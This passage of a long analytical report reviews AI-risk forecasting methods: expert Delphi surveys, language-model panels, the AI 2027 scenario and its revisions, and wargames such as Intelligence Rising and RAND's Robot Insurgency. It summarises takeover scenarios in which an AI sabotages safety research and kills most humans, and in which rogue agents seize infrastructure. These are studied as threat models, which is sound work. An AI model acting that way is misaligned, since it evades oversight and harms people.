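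Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. The effect of the dropouts on the results depends on what their estimates would have been. Suppose a panel's average estimate is 20%, and the fifth of its members who leave would have averaged 5%. Those who stay average about 24%, so the panel's average rises although nobody has changed their mind. If people left only for reasons unrelated to their estimates, such as being busy, the average would hardly change.

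The panelists were also specialists in AI risk rather than forecasters with a record of accurate predictions. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which such specialists often gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than the best forecasters did. Forecasting tournaments have produced probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but these aren't directly comparable because they refer to far larger disasters, with a threshold of 800 million deaths in one tournament.

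This uncertainty matters for the study's policy argument. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's web page, says most frameworks for governing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". The paper cites US guidelines on dam safety in support. But dam engineers have records of actual failures, whereas the paper describes its figures as "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". The study gives a good reason to investigate these risks further, but it doesn't show that they exceed a limit designed for dams.

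### The same number for different disasters

The study's main limitation for scenario work is that its questions cover broad categories, which better recruitment would not have fixed. Two experts might each give "weapons and cyberattacks" a 20% chance of catastrophe, one thinking of an engineered virus and the other of five years of ransomware. They would appear to agree, but they would want different safeguards. Saeri and colleagues recognise that experts may have imagined different routes to the same level of harm. They kept the categories broad because the survey was already long.

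Such an average is also hard to keep up to date. If all hospitals bought better backup systems, the second expert's estimate should fall and the first expert's should stay the same. Someone who had only the average couldn't work out how much to change it.

The study also did not ask how likely the same harms would be without AI, which SaferAI estimates as a separate step. When Slattery (2026), one of the researchers, announced the results in the post *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a reader, Vasco Grilo, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk. If they barely changed, AI might be involved in these harms without making them more likely.

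The results are more useful for deciding which scenarios to write first. A team could reasonably write about weapons and cyberattacks before overreliance on chatbots, which came 20th for severity. The order of the five highest-rated risks means little, because their average severities are all between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5.

### Replacing the experts

The ratings were about seven months old when the paper appeared in June 2026, and updating them would mean bringing a panel together again. One way to save time is to give some of the work to AI. In the 272-expert study, a language model helped the facilitator by summarising the experts' comments, which panellists could also read in full. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) proposes a version in which AI supports the synthesis and a small panel of senior experts interprets it. Lorenz and Fritz use AI in place of both the panellists and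 the facilitator.

In their procedure, five copies of one language model receive the same evidence but different invented roles, such as malware analyst or compliance officer. (SaferAI had used similar roles for most of its cyberattack models.) Each copy gives an estimate with reasons, another copy summarises the answers without attributing them, and the five then revise their estimates. The result is the average of the final estimates. Most of the tests used GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, two models from 2025 that newer ones now outperform.

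Nobody knows the answers to the questions such a panel would be used for, so Lorenz and Fritz tested the panel on similar questions with known answers. They took published scores of AI systems on three hacking benchmarks, hid one score at a time, and asked the panel to estimate it from the rest.

The correlation between estimated and actual scores was above 0.85 for both models on all three benchmarks. On Cybench, the average error was under five percentage points. The models might have seen some Cybench scores in training, but when Lorenz and Fritz asked them to recall the scores without showing them the others, the average errors were 13 to 19 points.

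A panel is well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the tasks to which it gives a 30% chance of success do succeed. On two of the three benchmarks, chance could explain any miscalibration. The third, CyberGym, has 1,507 tasks, enough to reveal smaller errors. The models were off by 2.1 to 4.5 points on it, and chance would explain at most about 0.6.

When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names and descriptions of the AI systems and the benchmark, the correlation on Cybench fell to around zero or below. On BountyBench it stayed at about 0.82, because the remaining table of numbers was informative by itself. Averaging the scores for each type of task gave a correlation of 0.79, which means that much of the panel's success on that benchmark required no expertise.

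These are sensible minimum tests, and a panel that failed them would be useless. But estimating a system's missing score from the scores of a dozen similar systems is much easier than estimating the frequency of an attack that has never happened.

### Comparisons with human panels

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three studies that had used human experts. In an earlier SaferAI study, two human panels had estimated how likely attackers were to succeed at developing malware with the help of AI, and their estimates differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1 was within 5.0 points of one of the panels, and Claude Opus 4.1 within 12.8. When two panels disagree this much, being close to one of them doesn't show that an estimate is right.

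The second comparison used SaferAI's nine experts on ransom attacks. The language models were close to the human medians for probabilities but not always for counts. For the most capable AI in the study, the median estimates were:

| Panel | Gangs | Attempts per gang per year | Total attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 310 | 8,370 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 175 | 900 | 157,500 |

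The last column is the product of the other two. All else equal, the expected loss would be about 19 times higher with Claude's figures than with GPT's. Both models gave similar reasons, including limits on how many gangs the market could support, so a reader couldn't use the explanations to decide which number to use.

In the third study, two language models and a group of human experts estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea level. For 2050 under strong warming, both models estimated about 65 millimetres and the human experts 120. Across the three studies, the models' answers were closest to the humans' on questions near familiar starting points and diverged as the questions moved further away, and catastrophic scenarios are very far from any such point.

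### Five roles, one model

A panel of five is useful because its members make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. If each estimate is typically off by *s*, and the errors of any two panellists have a correlation of ρ, the average of *k* estimates is typically off by

*s* × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*).

If *s* = 10 points and the panellists' errors are unrelated, a panel of five has an error of about 4.5 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the panel's error is 9.2 points with five panellists and 8.9 with a thousand.

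Lorenz and Fritz's results suggest that this correlation is high, although they didn't measure it. In the first round of the ransom study, different roles on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 points, while the same role on different models differed by 4.8. After the panellists had seen each other's answers, the difference between roles fell to 0.5 points and the difference between models to 4.4. Assigning a model a role, such as former intelligence officer, evidently doesn't give it the experience that goes with that role.

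Even models from different companies can share a mistake, since they learned from much of the same text. In SaferAI's worksheet, 30% of victims pay a ransom, and those who pay give $550,000 on average. Four of the five panellists in each model's panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, the average over all victims. The human experts started from $550,000, which Lorenz and Fritz consider the correct reading. The worksheet was ambiguous and I don't think the models' reading was foolish, but an analyst who confused the two averages would be off by a factor of 3.3.

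The second round made matters worse. The one Claude panellist who had started from $550,000 saw that the others were far lower and cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000, explaining that it was an outlier. Anonymity can't prevent this failure. The equivalent GPT panellist kept its estimate and correctly suggested that the others were measuring something different. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the first-round spread and from disagreements between models, because the final spread is too narrow.

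Human experts share errors too, particularly if they nominate each other for panels. But in the ransom study, one measure of the spread of the human experts' estimates fell by only about a quarter between rounds, from 0.73 to 0.55, while Claude's fell from 0.49 to 0.19. GPT's was only 0.10 in the first round.

### Cheap updates

Repeating the ransom study took about 11 minutes and cost $11 with GPT-5.1 or $76 with Claude Opus 4.1. Someone still has to prepare the evidence, but at that price an organisation could redo its estimates whenever a new AI model came out. It could also run a sensitivity analysis or reword a question without tiring the panel or anchoring it to its earlier answers. Rewording the ransom question brought every panellist's initial estimate to within 6% of $550,000.

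A quick update may not be justified by the evidence. Lorenz and Fritz gave the GPT panel new ice-sheet measurements from after 2018, which differed from the earlier trend by only 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres, less than their margins of error. The panel's median estimate for 2300 under strong warming fell from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. Lorenz and Fritz don't claim that a change this large was justified. If this had been an estimate of AI risk, a maintainer might have reported a 20% improvement based on almost no evidence.

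Language models are therefore better suited to updating a human panel's estimates than to replacing the panel. After each important change, an organisation could run at least two unrelated models and have a person read the first-round outliers. It could then reconvene the human experts for the few quantities on which the models disagree. In the ransom study, those would have been the number of gangs and how often they attack.

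## AI 2027: one long scenario and its upkeep

The Delphi panellists gave probabilities for broad categories of risk, and readers could not tell which disasters they had in mind. By contrast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes one disaster in detail, from the clumsy AI assistants of mid-2025 to the death of nearly all humans in 2030. The AI Futures Project, a small US non-profit, published the story on 3 April 2025. Its staff have since graded the story's predictions and repeatedly revised their own forecasts, first towards later dates and then towards earlier ones.

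### Written, scrapped and written again

The team wrote the period up to mid-2025 first, then each following period until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and repeated the process. They drew on extrapolated trends, about 25 tabletop exercises (role-play sessions about the arrival of advanced AI) and comments from over 100 people.

Eli Lifland, one of the writers, gave a fuller history in episode 50 (2026) of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety. Lifland wrote most of a first draft in early 2024, with some help from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Thomas Larsen joined about six months later, and the work took another nine months. Romeo Dean worked part-time on computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging, which Lifland thinks contributed a lot to the story's success.

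The same people wrote the story and made the forecasts behind it, an arrangement that Carpenter and his co-authors warn against. For computing power, the forecast came first and the writers copied it into the story. The forecasts of when AI would automate programming, and how soon far more capable AI would follow, came later. By then, changing the story's dates would have taken a lot of work, so the team used these forecasts mainly to explain its reasoning.

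AI 2027 originally ended in disaster. The writers then added a more hopeful ending, partly because they worried that a single ending would make them look too confident. They spent a while trying to write a version that ended well even if making the AI safe took longer than two or three months, but they could not make the international politics realistic. That failure, which came from having to write the events down in order, is one of the project's more useful results.

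### Burritos and bioweapons

In the story, companies in mid-2025 advertise AI assistants that can order a burrito, and the best ones cost hundreds of dollars a month. A fictional company, OpenBrain, then trains a model with 200 times as much computation as was used for GPT-4. By early 2026, AI software is improving 1.5 times as fast as it would without AI's help. In early 2027, China steals OpenBrain's best model. AI systems take over the company's programming and then its research, and by the end of the year they are superintelligent, meaning much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

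Meanwhile, there are signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research. Somebody resigns and leaks a memo to the New York Times, and a committee of officials and company staff votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, the company carries on, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer way of building AI, which works, though a few people may end up with most of the power.

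The writers knew that many of these details were unlikely. Lifland recalls giving the AI's particular goals in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. The whole story must be far less probable than that, because it also requires the other details to be right. Overlooking this is known as the conjunction fallacy.

Choosing the most likely event at every step would not have made the story realistic. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. A writer who always picks the more likely option will never include such an event, but the chance of at least one over three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67%, so a story without one is less likely than a story with one. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably contains too few strange events, although adding more would have given critics more to object to.

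### The year in the title

Many readers took the title as a prediction that AGI (artificial general intelligence) would arrive in 2027. By AGI the team means AI that can match or beat the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI to arrive, but that it would probably arrive later.

Those two beliefs are compatible. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the other 45% spread thinly over later years. The most likely year (the mode) is then 2027, but the date AGI is equally likely to arrive before or after (the median) is in mid-2029, and there is a 70% chance that AGI arrives after 2027.

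Kokotajlo's median forecast had moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander explained that the team kept the story in 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered that the most likely year, and "because it would be annoying to change". He suggested reading it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Alexander was candid about this, but most people who hear of the story will never see his post.

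On 22 November 2025 the writers added a notice to the story's foreword saying that they don't know when AGI will arrive, and that 2027 was their most likely year at publication but their medians were somewhat later. Misreadings of the forecast continued the next month, when the team released a new forecasting model and several newspapers reported on it. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) criticizes some articles for implying that the team had been confident about 2027, and others for comparing the old most likely year with a new median, which made the change look bigger than it was.

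### How the 65% was calculated

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) compared the scenario with what had happened. They estimated that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and judged that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. A note added in July raised the estimate to about 75%, based on a preliminary analysis of newer data.

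The grade combines some very different results:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the story had scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best real score was 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.
- OpenAI's yearly rate of revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- The story had company valuations of $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI reached that level only in October.
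- Growth in computing power was mostly on pace, though the largest single training run may not have been.

The grade depends heavily on the method of averaging. A footnote in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* explains that seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The authors instead averaged within each category and then across categories, which gave a lower grade of 58% to 66%. In a simplified case where the seven computing predictions were exactly on pace and the other eight, in four categories, were all at half pace, the plain average would be 73% and the average of the five categories 60%. The authors' choice seems reasonable, because most of their uncertainty is about what a given amount of computing power will achieve, not how much there will be.

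On one measure, whether AI has progressed as fast as AI 2027 predicted depends on which version of the prediction is used. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a programming task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before AI usually fails at it. Progress on this "time horizon" was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of AI 2027's forecasting model that matched the scenario's dates, but only 0.66 times as fast as in a graph the AI 2027 team had shared, which contained an error.

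The blog Second Thoughts objected that the average hid the most important result. The story depends on AI speeding up AI research, and on that measure the authors gave themselves only 17%. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the figure was so low mainly because they had changed their minds about the starting point. In an invented example, a forecaster expects AI's boost to research to grow from 20% to 40% in a year, then learns that it went from 5% to 23%. The boost grew by only 3 of the predicted 20 points if measured from the original starting point, but by 18 if measured from the corrected one. The reply is therefore fair about the rate of growth, but at 18 points a year the boost would still reach 40% about 11 months late.

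The authors then used the grade to adjust the story's dates. The most dramatic part begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, those 21 months become 32, which moves the start to the end of 2027. The same calculation moves superintelligence to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they expected the dramatic part to run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

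Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, graded the story again in August and got 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and the averaging. They had dropped the oldest predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores on which progress had been slow, so the rise from 65% doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up. They also reported that two of the story's predictions for mid-2026 had not come true: that China would merge its AI projects, and that OpenBrain would be able to keep out professional criminals. But the best Chinese models did seem to be roughly six months behind, as in the story.

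### Later, then sooner

The team's forecasts changed much more than the story did. The next table gives the two main forecasters' medians. An "automated coder" is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
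| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In 2025, the team moved its forecasts to later dates, partly because it corrected errors in its model. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved them earlier again, because METR's revised test showed faster progress and the newest models continued the trend. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, more because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him than because of a new measurement.

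The team planned to update the forecasts every quarter, but the next update came out in mid-August. The rush to finish *AI 2040*, the team's next big scenario, delayed it, as did a post on regulation and changes to the forecasting model.

The August update added a simple way to forecast when an automated coder would arrive. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working without it. He guessed that the gain was doubling every five months and that an automated coder would make programming 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028. If the gain doubled every three and a half months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested, the date would be November 2027.

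Three forecasters who used the same model still disagreed widely. Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that the automated coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070, so no single scenario could represent both forecasts.

In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) responded to a METR report on Anthropic. METR had estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which meant this kind of acceleration had come five months earlier than in the scenario. All of them now expected an AI that could replace a company's whole research staff to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave AGI a 35% to 65% chance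 of arriving before 2028.

This reverses February's result, when AI's contribution to research received the lowest grade. The two measures differ slightly, because February's covered software research and November's covered overall progress. The new figure also comes from one company and is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any overall acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times, and the lower end would support a much weaker conclusion. Still, the team had badly underestimated the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the probability of such a large speed-up by November below 4%.

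The published story stayed in 2027 throughout because its dates are hard to change. Lifland says that a figure for computing power is fairly easy to alter, but that moving the key events to 2028 or 2029 would take a great deal of work. Everything later in the story depends on when those events happen, including how far behind China is and what governments have noticed by then.

Leaving the text alone turned out fairly well. If the team had set out in January 2026 to move the story to 2030, the work would have taken months and the new version would have looked out of date by November. Leaving it alone also lets readers grade the original forecasts, since repeated corrections would have hidden any errors. The drawback is that readers get the forecasts of April 2025 unless they notice the foreword and follow its link to the current ones.

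### A curve that goes to infinity

The most detailed criticism came from a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), published in June 2025, examines the forecasts that accompanied the story. Much of it concerns the assumption that AI's time horizon might grow "superexponentially", with each doubling taking less time than the one before.

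The assumption that each doubling takes less time than the last has a large effect on the forecast. Suppose the time horizon is now one hour, the first doubling takes five months, and an automated coder needs a horizon of 2,048 hours, or about a year of work. Getting there takes 11 doublings. At a steady rate, they take 55 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, they take 34 months, and the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months.

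The superexponential forecast then barely depends on how capable AI is today. This was another of titotal's complaints, and it should worry anyone who uses the forecast. If the first horizon is 64 times shorter, at just under a minute, the steady curve reaches the target 30 months later, but the superexponential curve reaches it only seven months later.

Lifland responds that the curve must eventually bend upwards, because if AI becomes better than people at tasks of every length, its horizon will be infinite. Lifland also thinks that going from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one minute to five. Both arguments are plausible, but neither establishes when the curve will bend. Lifland admits that the curve's shape is very hard to set, and chose it mostly by intuition, with a little weight on past data. The chance of superexponential growth was 45%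 in the original model and is about 90% in the later one.

The team accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the model. Partly as a result, Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2031 to 2033 that July. Lifland rejected titotal's arguments against the value of this kind of forecasting, and titotal thought most of the objections still applied to a version of the model released in June. An outside review, *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, welcomed the critique but judged that in several places titotal demanded too close a match with past data.

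The events of 2026 don't settle the argument. The team's dates look better than they did in January, but its improved model did not predict the November evidence. In August Lifland had moved the model's dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes, but the next big mistake to be found had made the dates too late.

### Only one path

Another complaint is that grading the early chapters does little to test the later ones. A reader of Second Thoughts argued that *AI 2027* tells two stories, one of ordinary progress until early 2027 and one of an enormous leap after that. Good predictions about burrito-ordering assistants are weak evidence about the leap. The same reader thought the story greatly underestimates the unrest that mass unemployment would cause. Lifland replied to a similar point that evidence about a leap will appear beforehand but will need careful interpretation. The acceleration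 reported in November is evidence of this sort, but it concerns how fast AI improves and shows almost nothing about whether the AI would turn on people.

Before publication, the AI Futures Project warned on its website that any forecast so specific "will inevitably be inaccurate". The writers hoped that other people would supply different paths, and the project offers $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario and $100 for finding an error on its *About Us* page. Some people sent in scenarios, but Lifland found them less exciting than the team had hoped. The team also considered adding an ending in which AGI takes longer, to show that they weren't confident about 2027, but has not done so.

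The two existing endings share every event up to the committee's vote in 2027, so they help a reader think about that decision but not about a world in which AI progress stalls.

### Ten futures instead of one

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, worked on a set of scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025, overlapping with the last months of work on *AI 2027*. Its researchers began with 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI. They kept nine, leaving out those that were mainly causes or effects of others, such as job losses, which depend largely on what AI can do.

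The researchers treated each factor as a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast, or whether 20 or more countries sign a binding safety agreement. Nine such questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers. The researchers narrowed these down by looking for pairs and triplets of answers that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For instance, they ruled out an escalating race between the US and China without automated AI research, which removed 128 combinations. That assumption is debatable, since governments might race because they expect automated AI research, even before anyone has it.

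The researchers then grouped what remained into about ten stories and wrote them year by year. Some involve slow progress, others a negotiated pause, a war over Taiwan or a loss of control over AI. Twenty experts commented, including Kokotajlo and Lifland, but none had a direct industry affiliation. The researchers had assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict, and after the feedback they added a second version in which it leads to a long, tense stand-off.

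A set of scenarios like this can show which assumptions change the outcome. A policymaker can check whether a proposed treaty would still be useful if AI progress stalled, which nobody can do with *AI 2027* alone. Readers are also less likely to mistake ten stories for a prediction. But a set can mislead by what it omits. The Centre's researchers left out the case in which powerful AI models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy. Counting the bad outcomes in the set would therefore give the wrong impression of the danger.

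The ten stories are also less detailed than *AI 2027*. A yes-or-no answer on whether AI speeds up research threefold doesn't show the month-by-month changes that made *AI 2027* possible to grade. The Centre did give yearly figures for two measures, the largest training run and a test of AI research skills, but it describes the test scores as illustrations, not predictions. At least one of the ten stories will usually be close to what happens, so it is hard for the set as a whole to be wrong.

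The Centre considered giving the scenarios probabilities but decided against it because it wanted readers to take each one seriously. That choice makes the set harder to maintain. With probabilities, the Centre could have responded to a year like 2026 by rating the fast scenarios as more likely and the slow ones as less likely, without rewriting either. Instead, it has to work new events into the text. The researchers found that one or two months of news could change a scenario substantially, and they had to add the rise of the Chinese developer DeepSeek in the final revisions, without another structured round of expert comments.

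### Three people for nine months

*AI 2027* took more than a year to produce. Lifland's work in the first six months and that of three full-time writers over the next nine add up to about 33 person-months, not counting Dean, Alexander, the reviewers and the people who built the website.

The next scenario, *AI 2040*, was also slow to produce. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) wrote in July 2026 that it had taken most of the team's time for the past year. The same team also maintained the forecasts. *AI 2040* is a recommendation, not a forecast, and describes how the US and Chinese governments could delay superintelligence until 2040.

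AI Futures Project now lists seven staff, two of whom mainly handle management and operations. Most of its money comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic funder, and one large individual donor. In 2025 it sought $1.9 million to $4.7 million to keep operating until the end of 2026 and hire up to five people (AI Futures Project, 2025). By September it had received $1.44 million from the fund and $3.05 million from private donors. This is generous for a small research group, but unlike the Treasury's exercise, the project is not backed by law, and losing either main donor could end the updates.

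When *AI 2040* came out, Kokotajlo and colleagues had not decided what to do next. They thought they might start another big scenario, but added that "these megaprojects take so much time".

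## Role-play exercises with officials and researchers

Writing a story like *AI 2027* means deciding what every government and company does next. In a role-play or tabletop exercise, different people with different goals make those decisions. *AI 2027* drew on such exercises, but other groups run them as projects in their own right. The exercises are good for finding things that nobody has prepared for, but they provide very little evidence about how likely a disaster is.

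### How a session produces surprises

Suppose four people play out the cloud story, in which criminals shut down a large provider. A facilitator gives each player a role and a private aim. The head of the cloud provider wants to keep the break-in quiet until the quarterly results are out. The health minister wants to keep every hospital open, the interior minister wants to catch the criminals, and the head of a rival provider wants more customers.

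In the first turn, all four hear that services in two regions are failing, and each writes down an action without seeing the others'. The provider's head blames routine maintenance. The rival guesses that something is wrong and offers emergency transfers at half price. The facilitator, who decides what happens, rules that the rival's systems fail too, because so many customers accept the offer. Nobody planned this outcome, and it differs from the written story, in which a customer with a second provider was safe.

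After the exercise, the players reveal their aims and discuss what went wrong. The health minister might learn that the provider had no duty to tell the government anything.

If each of the four players chooses among three actions, one turn has 3⁴ = 81 combinations, and three turns have more than half a million. An author writes only one of these histories. The facilitator also has a lot of influence, because the surprise disappears if the facilitator decides that the rival's systems cope with the extra customers.

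*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tabletop exercises from decision games and full-scale wargames. In a decision game, which takes an hour or two, players answer questions about a situation, and their answers usually don't affect what happens next. A full-scale wargame can last more than a week and take over a year to plan, and it often has a separate team of umpires.

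### Intelligence Rising

Their paper is about Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise on the race to build advanced AI. Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge began it in 2017 as free-form role play and gave it a full set of rules in 2019. Two teams play states, such as the US and China, and two play technology companies. Each team has its own conditions for winning, and there are also conditions under which everybody loses. A turn works like this:

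1. Each team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of.
2. It also divides its research effort between two kinds of AI, one based on language and one on learning by trial and error.
3. The facilitator resolves all the teams' choices together, using scores for each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power. Teams may keep some choices secret.
4. New AI abilities bring "concerns", harmful side effects that the players can try to reduce.

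Research can eventually lead to AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. The facilitator then decides how safe that AI is.

Three facilitators ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, for a total of almost 200 hours of play. Most games had 8 to 12 players, but five held at conferences had 20 to 60. The hosts included universities, think tanks, four AI companies and two insurers. Of the 43 games, 22 were paid workshops.

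In most games, the companies moved faster than governments could plan for. Governments tended to react to problems after they appeared, and even their forward-looking policies were often too modest. Players repeatedly negotiated international agreements, which then came under strain. Cybersecurity mattered a lot, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

The facilitators were supposed to fill in a form after each game, but did so for only 17 of the 43. They also wrote reports for clients after about a quarter of the games. For many of the rest, they had only their memories. For the paper, each facilitator separately listed answers to three questions, including which storylines kept recurring. Alexander Saeri, later the first author of the 272-expert Delphi study, then led a session in which they grouped the answers and agreed on the five most important insights.

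### What the rules put in

The finding that governments act too slowly is partly a product of the game's design. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they built the game so that companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early. The new evidence from the sessions is that people playing governments usually failed to act early enough, but the rules and the facilitator determine what counts as early enough. For example, a government that acts in turn 3 may succeed if a law takes one turn to have any effect, but may be too late if it takes two.

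Another of the five insights is that a few companies and states hold most of the power over AI's development. There are good reasons outside the game to believe this, such as the cost of computing power, but a game with only four teams was almost certain to produce this result.

The facilitators also helped design the game and wrote the paper. They acknowledge that their recollections aren't independent, because they regularly compared notes, and that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions. They had a reason to do so, since one purpose of the game is to raise awareness of catastrophic AI risks.

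The players weren't typical either. In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. All five conference games took place at events of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members already worry about AI. If players expect an AI race, they may be more likely to start one in the game.

In 2023, the designers added a "policy tree" based on recent research into how to govern advanced AI. Comparing games with and without it could have helped to separate the players' behaviour from the effects of the rules. The finding would be stronger if governments still fell behind with these policies in front of them, but if they kept up, their earlier failures may have come from a lack of ideas. Gruetzemacher and colleagues excluded the games with the policy tree from their analysis. The core rules therefore stayed nearly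 the same across the 43 games, which makes the games easier to compare, but those rules predate ChatGPT.

### RAND and the rogue agents

RAND's exercises are shorter and give the players less control over events. RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, held over two months starting in spring 2025. The players act as the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Each run takes two hours and requires no preparation.

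In the first turn, a huge cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks are reported worldwide. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through the world's digital systems and taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

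A total of 50 people took part, but the groups were very different:

| Run | Current or former officials | Analysts from RAND and elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 11 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 |

Notetakers recorded each discussion, including needs that the players only implied. RAND analysts who had watched the sessions then searched the notes for issues that the decisions depended on, and for capabilities and plans that the government might need.

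All four groups wanted to know who was behind the attack, because the best responses to different attackers were incompatible. If China was responsible, players would consider the attack an act of war and want to deter a move against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they would need China's help to lock down networks. All four groups also doubted that the government could shut down particular robots or vehicles without shutting down everything. In the second turn, they all wanted to attack the rogue AI but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics.

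Only two groups discussed how the public would react, and they disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines. Only one group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and internet systems that officials would use to coordinate their response.

The shared concerns probably came from the scenario rather than from who was invited, since a group made up entirely of officials raised the same ones as a group that was almost all analysts. The scenario was written to hide the attacker's identity, so it is unsurprising that the players asked about it. It is more informative that they could find few good responses that would work whoever was responsible. Those they did find included protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be infected.

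The second turn is the same whatever the players decide in the first, so the exercise can't show whether a better initial response would have contained the agents. By Gruetzemacher and colleagues' definitions, it is closer to a decision game, and it produces players' reactions to events that RAND wrote in advance.

This makes the scenario easy to keep up to date. The attack is set in late 2025 or early 2026, which has already passed, but RAND can change the date without rewriting a long story. Players assume that the world is as it is today except where the scenario differs, so each new group brings current knowledge. The published findings, however, still reflect what 50 people knew in 2025.

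### Would another group find the same thing?

RAND has repeated its exercises more often than most organisations have. Rich Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, taking over 1,400 hours of participants' time. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now says it has run hundreds of simulations. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a later report in the series, covers ten runs with 119 participants, in which an AI-designed virus escapes and causes a pandemic.

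Repeating a scenario is useful, but it isn't the same as replicating an experiment. Smith and colleagues made small changes to Robot Insurgency between runs to sharpen the discussion, and they ran it only four times. A topic that comes up in half of all sessions would still come up in all four about one time in 16.

A better test would keep the scenario fixed and change one thing. Smith and colleagues suggest giving some future groups the ability to identify the attacker quickly. If those groups made better decisions than the others, that would be a reason to develop the ability. But 52 runs of nine scenarios is about six runs per scenario, so an even split would compare three groups with three, and one unusually forceful player could affect the result.

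More runs would also only show more reliably how people behave in the exercise. The rogue AI attacks in every run of Robot Insurgency because RAND wrote it that way, so more runs can't help estimate how often such attacks would happen. Intelligence Rising has more varied endings, but if 30 of the 43 games had ended in disaster, the 70% rate would describe games with those rules, facilitators and players. Nobody knows how that rate relates to the real risk.

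### A missing common framework

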